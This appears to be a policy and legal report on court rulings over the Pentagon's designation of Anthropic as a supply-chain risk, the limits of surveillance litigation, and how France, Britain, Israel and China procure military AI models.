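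Lin made a finding relevant to the dispute over the raid in Venezuela. Michael had cited an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation, but his statement does not make clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or thought the task was wrong. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the government took any of its measures, that Anthropic did not object to that use of its tools. Any remaining doubts at the Pentagon were about whether to believe him.

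### Free speech and due process

To show illegal retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that it would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even if the company had refused "all lawful uses" without saying so publicly. Lin disagreed because the two prohibitions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. The first mention of a supply-chain risk in the files came after newspapers had reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei published his refusal. In his memorandum, Michael listed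 the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs, because an agency needs to be able to end a bad working relationship. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because a customer cannot order other companies to boycott its former supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that rule. At a hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

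Lin held that due process gave Anthropic a right to hear the reasons and answer them before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which found that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. A reply could have made a difference in Anthropic's case, because Michael's main fear was that the company could access Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have shown him within days that it had no such access.

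Lin rejected some of Anthropic's arguments. She found that the company had not proved that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers, and that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings and conceded that no statute authorized it. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and his lawyers would not agree to an order against it. Lin therefore granted a permanent injunction and set aside the designation, again leaving the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier.

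Even Thayer, who disagreed with the ruling and had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepted Lin's point that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### The D.C. Circuit refuses to intervene

The D.C. Circuit had earlier signaled a different view. On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They concluded that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" did not justify a court interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran.

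The judges also called Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms "the impetus for the determination", in text excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Lin had found that Anthropic's speech was the likely cause.

The panel was openly divided at oral argument on 19 May. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

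### The September decision

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion in an opinion by Katsas. Most importantly, they read "manipulate" in § 4713 as requiring no bad motive. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk even if it acts openly and means well.

The wording of the law gives the majority's reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate". But courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the earlier items, and here those items, sabotage and malicious functions, describe hostile acts. The majority's reading is also very broad. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so almost any of them could "manipulate" its product's function under that reading.

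CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might get them excluded. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary definition even though the hearings and reports behind the 2018 law show that Congress had other threats in mind. That history helps Anthropic only if the judges find the word ambiguous, and some judges give such material little weight even then.

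The majority's best point, as reported in Bot Mutiny, is that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude that the Pentagon will need. The point rests on Anthropic's own public claims, and the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei on how training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A buyer who disagrees with those values has reason to wonder how the next version will behave.

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, and Anthropic got neither. The majority treated any mistake about this as harmless because the Pentagon told Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. It rejected the due process claim for similar reasons. The Pentagon reconsidered and answered Anthropic by early June, evidently against the company, since a second petition soon joined the first. Hegseth had told the public on 27 February, "This decision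 is final," so a hearing after the fact was always likely to end that way.

Finally, the majority found no causal link between the exclusion and protected speech. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, and Anthropic's support for regulating AI played no part in the decision.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. Her remarks in May suggest she would have required some sign of malice, which would make her reading of § 4713 similar to Lin's reading of § 3252.

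Her warning that Anthropic's successor could face the same label points to a serious weakness in the majority's position. If refusing a contract term makes a company a risk, the Pentagon can treat any supplier that bargains hard as a security risk, and that supplier loses far more than one contract. Katsas and Rao could reply that the law still requires a written finding of necessity and that Congress can narrow the law. But the exclusion survived even though Michael's memorandum did not discuss any milder measure.

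### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because Congress wrote the second law more broadly and Lin did not interpret it. A company that openly limits its product may "manipulate" it without being an "adversary" who "subverts" a system.

The courts' views on speech are harder to reconcile, because both designations rest on Michael's memorandum. It lists, in order, Anthropic's terms, its supposed demand for a role in operational decisions, its use of the press, and its questions about an operation. Katsas could point to the terms, and Lin could point to the use of the press. The most likely explanation is that officials had mixed motives, and were angry about Anthropic's refusal but angrier that it was public.

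Lin has much the stronger argument about the president's order and Hegseth's post. No contract term explains why the Office of Personnel Management had to block Claude, or why an airline that carries troops should stop using it. The exclusion from Pentagon systems is a closer question, since a buyer may drop a supplier who refuses a term the buyer needs, but it can do that by ending the contract. The Pentagon says it also had to keep Claude out of subcontractors' products, which is a real difficulty because so much of its access to Claude came through Palantir and Amazon. Lin noted that Michael never gave this reason at the time, and that the ordinary rules for barring a contractor already cover most subcontracts above $45,000.

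The judges also differed over how far to trust the Pentagon. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but she wanted some specific reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Katsas and Rao thought it enough that Claude had refused some government requests and that the Pentagon was unsure what the model would do next. Such a prediction is almost impossible to disprove, and it can rest on events that look harmless on examination, such as the commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

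### Where the cases stood in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree. Morse writes that in three major cases since 2018, the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts reject most such requests, but a divided panel and a new reading of a rarely used law improve Anthropic's chances. No decision was public by early December.

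The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has ruled, but Lin's final judgment has since replaced the temporary order, so any serious challenge must now be to the judgment. The Ninth Circuit is not known to have ruled on the injunction or the judgment.

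For now, the § 3252 designation and the government-wide ban are not in force, but the § 4713 exclusion is. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and the Pentagon may exclude it from Pentagon contracts and subcontractors' work on them. The Pentagon had already finished replacing Claude by early October. If Anthropic wins on every claim, it will regain the right to compete for military work, but no court will order the Pentagon to buy from it.

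### Whether the courts used classified evidence

None of this litigation seems to have depended on secret evidence. Lin wrote that the government "filed the entire Administrative Record on the Court’s public docket", so the evidence behind the § 3252 designation is public. The 2018 law lets the government show classified material to the D.C. Circuit's judges alone, but that court's docket up to mid-November lists no classified or sealed filing, and the four-volume, 422-page appendix of evidence is public.

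Because the Pentagon's reasons were public, outsiders could argue about them in court. Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Section 3252 allows the defense secretary to limit what the government discloses about a designation, and it bars review "in any Federal court" of actions taken "under such authority". Lawfare argued in the spring that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. For example, it may cover only the decision to limit disclosure, and not the designation itself. No court had to decide whether the bar applied, because the president and Hegseth had announced everything on social media. A secretary who instead excluded a supplier by private letter and withheld the reasons could argue that no court may hear the supplier's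 complaint.

The courts were judging Anthropic's exclusion from contracts, and nobody asked them whether the military had used Claude lawfully. They also did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased location data, or what counts as human judgment in an autonomous weapon. The operation that Anthropic's executive had asked about came up only as evidence about whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

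### What a person under surveillance would face

Someone who suspects that an intelligence agency has used a model to read their messages has no proof comparable to the letter a company receives when it loses a contract. To sue, the imagined machinist in Ohio, whose emails to a foreign arms broker put him at the top of an analyst's list of suspects overnight, would first have to show standing, meaning that the government had caused him an actual injury or was about to.

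In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the Section 702 program. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to be watching, and some had begun traveling overseas to speak in person. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing. It found that their fears depended on a chain of guesses that the government would target their contacts, use this program rather than another, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting the communications, and pick up their own conversations. The travel costs did not give them standing either, because otherwise people could create standing by spending money on their fears.

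AI could in theory make standing a little easier to show. If software examines every message an agency has stored, a person whose messages are in the database no longer has to guess whether they were examined. But the machinist would still have to prove that his emails were there. The government could also argue that nobody is injured when software reads a message until a person sees the result.

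Leaks have helped plaintiffs establish standing to challenge surveillance more than legal argument has. After Edward Snowden revealed an order to Verizon for its customers' call records, the American Civil Liberties Union, itself a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York found that the ACLU had standing and that the NSA's call records program was illegal.

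### State secrets

If a plaintiff shows standing, the government may still invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned formally claims the privilege after personally considering the matter. If the judge agrees there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, the court excludes the evidence. Sometimes this ends the case, because neither side can argue it without the secret.

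In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its tapping of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court found that the foundation had enough evidence of injury to continue, but ended the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing how the program worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

Press reports might not solve the machinist's problem. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm the location of a CIA prison in Poland that newspapers and a European court had already described. The government could take the same position on reports that the NSA has used Claude Mythos. It has a reasonable argument, because foreign services learn more from an official confirmation than from a rumor. But the privilege depends on officials telling the truth about the danger. In the 1953 case that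 established it, the Air Force withheld an accident report from the widows of men killed in a bomber crash. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

### The surveillance court and criminal trials

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court see classified files, so they don't have the problem of missing evidence, but they usually hear only from the government. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside expert with a security clearance when a case raises a new or important legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. The question of whether an AI model's own searches count as queries about Americans would surely qualify. The machinist could not take part, and he would learn the answer only if the executive branch released the opinion.

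Companies that receive surveillance orders may challenge them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, as Yahoo did long before Anthropic sued. In 2007, Yahoo refused to hand over customers' messages without individual warrants. It lost there and on appeal, and faced fines of $250,000 a day if it did not comply. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. An AI developer has less opportunity to bring such a challenge, since an agency that runs Claude on messages it already holds does not need to order Anthropic to do anything.

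Criminal defendants have the best chance of challenging the surveillance in court, because the government must notify them when it uses evidence from Section 702 against them. Agron Hasbajrami, whom federal agents arrested in New York in 2011, received this notice only after he had pleaded guilty. In December 2024 a federal judge held that the FBI's warrantless searches for his messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she declined to suppress the evidence. The government need not tell defendants that a model picked out the messages. It also doesn't have to notify people it watches but never charges.

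People overseas whom the military targets with a model's help have even less recourse. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked them to terrorists, but the court held that judges may not decide whether a president chose the right target. The same rule would probably end a suit by the families of the children killed in Minab before they could ask for Maven's logs.

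## Procurement in France, Britain, Israel and China

Much of what the public knows about the American purchases comes from lawsuits. For the other countries, the information comes from a French ministry's press release, compulsory procurement notices in Britain, a newspaper investigation of Israel's purchases, and the Chinese army's tender website.

### France and Mistral

France buys language models for its armed forces from Mistral, a Paris developer. The armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement sets general terms under which the ministry can place orders later. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists the users as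 the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and attached bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the deal. It had signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. No price appears to be public.

Marchandon reported that Mistral said its models would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune them on defense data. By October 2026, their uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and steering a robot unit called Pendragon, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026). If the ministry runs the models on its own computers, Mistral probably sees as little of their use as Anthropic saw on American classified networks.

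Mistral does not seem to want to see more of how customers use its models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He thought the defense ministry had far more legitimacy to make those choices, and accepted responsibility only for choosing his customers, who include the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg. The French ministry seems to have obtained without a dispute what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, though the contract may contain limits that Mensch did not mention.

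Having a national supplier mainly protects France from losing access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US government effectively ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, Fable and Mythos, including users in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (defensebrief, *Shifting the Narrative*). Washington cannot cut off a Mistral model running on a French military server. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, has told a French commission of inquiry that Mythos should not scan the army's code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse (The Decoder, *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*). He was criticizing a competitor, but the June order supports his warning about dependence. The drawback of relying on a French supplier is that the best public models still come from American companies.

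France can still become dependent on Mistral, and the ministry seems aware of the risk of closed systems. Its procurement directorate is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia, a command system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, has so far failed to win EU funding because it was judged "too typically French".

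Buying from a domestic supplier does little for outside oversight. Under an instruction from the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's director answers to a committee chaired by the minister, so the ministry supervises an agreement in which it is also the customer.

### Britain's American suppliers

In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to build a "sovereign" cloud for the British defense ministry. The data centers are in Britain, and the ministry said the cloud would support defense intelligence and help Britain share information with allies, including the United States, according to SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google*. "Sovereign" here refers to control over the data, while an American company still makes the software.

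A deal with Palantir is better documented. On 17 December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence decided to pay the company £240.6 million for three years of software and support from April 2026, and it published its intention that afternoon in *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025). The software is for "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making across classifications". The ministry made the award without a competition, under special rules for defense and security. The standstill, a pause before signing that gives rivals a chance to object, lasted eight working days over the Christmas period and ended on 30 December.

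These notices are public online and give the price, dates and procedure, which is more than the Pentagon volunteered about most of its 2026 agreements for classified networks. But the published description mentions only "data analytics capabilities", so a reader cannot tell whether the package includes a frontier model, or what limits a developer has placed on it.

The UK Ministry of Defence announced its first large program aimed specifically at frontier models in *Programme Frontier*, a notice of 7 July 2026. It plans to spend about £100 million, with about £8 million for the first contracts. The program is to cover "every part of Defence" but starts with tools for the centers that monitor military networks. The ministry wants products it can install within months, not demonstrations on mock systems.

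The ministry may also give lower scores to services hosted or controlled outside the United Kingdom, and it expects bidders with such dependencies to provide "a clear roadmap towards sovereign control or operation". An American developer would find this difficult, because real British control would probably mean handing over the model's weights. The ministry may therefore have to choose between the best model and one that the US government cannot switch off. It published the notice less than four weeks after the June order against Anthropic. The order may have influenced the wording, though officials could easily have drafted the notice earlier.

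### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls. The report described "vast quantities" of calls from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025). The Associated Press had published an investigation of the military's use of Microsoft products that February, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access*.

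Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not name the AI services, so the public cannot tell whether they included OpenAI's models, which Microsoft also sells.

Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had never opened the customer's files. It had searched its own records, such as financial statements and internal emails, and found evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. Such records can show how much data a customer stores and where, but not whose voices are in the recordings. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

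"Could not" means something different here than it did for Anthropic, which had no connection to the classified networks where Claude ran. Microsoft operated the servers but had promised not to read its customers' files. Whether it could have read them anyway depends on who held the encryption keys, which Smith did not discuss. The promise is sensible, since few hospitals or banks would use a cloud whose owner opened their files in response to every press accusation. But it means that Microsoft can enforce its ban on mass surveillance only when someone else finds the evidence. Without the press reports, the company would probably have had no reason to search its records.

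Microsoft cut off the unit's access seven weeks after the article was published. By then, the unit seems to have already moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions. There is little reason to think the surveillance stopped when Microsoft ended its part in it. Microsoft also kept its cybersecurity work for Israel.

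Employees had protested too, and about a dozen of them had been dismissed by Microsoft or arrested by the police. AFP reported that by May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind were protesting against sales to Israeli and American forces.

### Chinese tenders for DeepSeek and other models

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase requests online, where foreign researchers collect them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous, its name began appearing in the requests. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that it had found a dozen tenders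 referring to DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. China's defense ministry and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions.

Some tenders name both the model and its intended use. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick quote one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another was for using DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a military laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules bar from export to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, whose license bans military use.

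Two committees of the US House of Representatives added newer examples of Chinese military requests in November 2026. A request from May 2026 named four families of Chinese models, all of which had to work on an internal military network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Other requests concerned a command system and help with writing medical records.

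A tender is good evidence that a military unit wanted a model for a particular job at a particular time, but it does not prove that the unit bought the model, that the product worked or that anybody used it. An award notice also names the winner, though it does not show whether the winner delivered on time or whether soldiers used the product. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that close to three quarters of the 338 winners of AI contracts were nontraditional vendors that reported no state ownership.

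Counting tenders can also mislead. The House report describes a notice of 10 July for a cyber training range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice of March 2025, so the two may concern a single project. The March notice asked for "DeepSeek and other large models", which would let a supplier install a different model. The PLA presumably keeps its most secret purchases off the website, so researchers see an unrepresentative sample and cannot infer from a lack of tenders for, say, nuclear command that the PLA has no plans to use AI models there.

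McFaul and Bresnick concede that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, yet they conclude there is "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to deploy military AI. That conclusion is less well supported than their caveat. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Both groups were arguing for tighter restrictions, one on chips and the other on Chinese models, so they had a reason to read the tenders as signs of rapid progress.

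Research papers and patents can give outsiders slightly better evidence of actual use because they describe things their authors have built, though a laboratory experiment is still far from a deployed system. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defense.

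### Outside checks

A French commission of inquiry can question a supplier like Mensch in public, but by law it cannot obtain secret documents about national defense. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may see secrets, though the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. In Israel, a subcommittee of the Knesset, the parliament, hears from the intelligence services in private. China's legislature provides no comparable public scrutiny.

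People who suspect surveillance have a better chance in some European courts than in American ones. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who cannot prove that an agency watched them, and since 2015 a special panel of France's highest administrative court has been able to examine classified surveillance files. Someone like the machinist in Ohio would get past the first step there, which he probably would not in the United States. But neither body exists to review the terms of AI contracts.

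Freedom of information laws give the least access to information about the most secret procurement. Britain's act exempts all information about the intelligence agencies outright, but officials must weigh the public interest before withholding defense or commercial information. Israel's law excludes military intelligence, France's protects defense secrets, and China's disclosure rules do not cover the army.

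Press scrutiny achieved more in Israel's case than any official body is known to have, even though Israeli journalists work under a military censor. In China's case, foreign researchers and reporters provide most of the scrutiny, and they depend on the PLA continuing to publish its tenders.

### Could vendors and ministries fall out in the same way?

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) argues that this leaves a developer with only its contract, so Europe "cannot have this argument at all". The comparison with the United States is misleading, because Anthropic had no AI statute to rely on either. It used procurement law and the Constitution to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk. A French supplier could take a contract dispute to the administrative courts.

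Mistral is unlikely to come into conflict with the French ministry because it does not want to limit what the ministry does. That could change if Mistral's employees objected, as Google's have, or if new owners took a different view. The ministry could then keep running the models already on its servers, but it would eventually need new ones.

Britain is more exposed because its American suppliers may set their own limits. The Procurement Act 2023 allows ministers to bar a supplier that threatens national security, subject to appeal in court, so a case like Anthropic's is legally possible. But a ministry with few alternatives would hurt itself by using that power. A dispute could also start in Washington, as it did in June, and then neither the ministry nor the vendor could settle it. President Trump's June memorandum bars vendors from disabling models used by American forces, but that protection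 does not extend to British forces.

In Israel, a vendor and a military customer have already come into conflict, but there the vendor, Microsoft, ended the service. Neither side had much reason to fight, because Microsoft did not need the Israeli military unit's business and the unit could move its data elsewhere, much faster than the Pentagon could stop using Claude.

Open conflict between an AI developer and the military seems least likely in China. The military can download open models such as DeepSeek's and run them without permission. DeepSeek's early license banned military use, but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard open-source license with no such ban. Developers may also be in direct contact with the military. The House committees had "moderate confidence" that visits to the developer Zhipu by people associated with a PLA cyber unit, most recently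 in August, indicated a channel between the company and the unit, though the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work. A developer that objected could stop publishing its weights, but explaining its objections publicly, as Amodei did, would be far more dangerous in China than in the United States.
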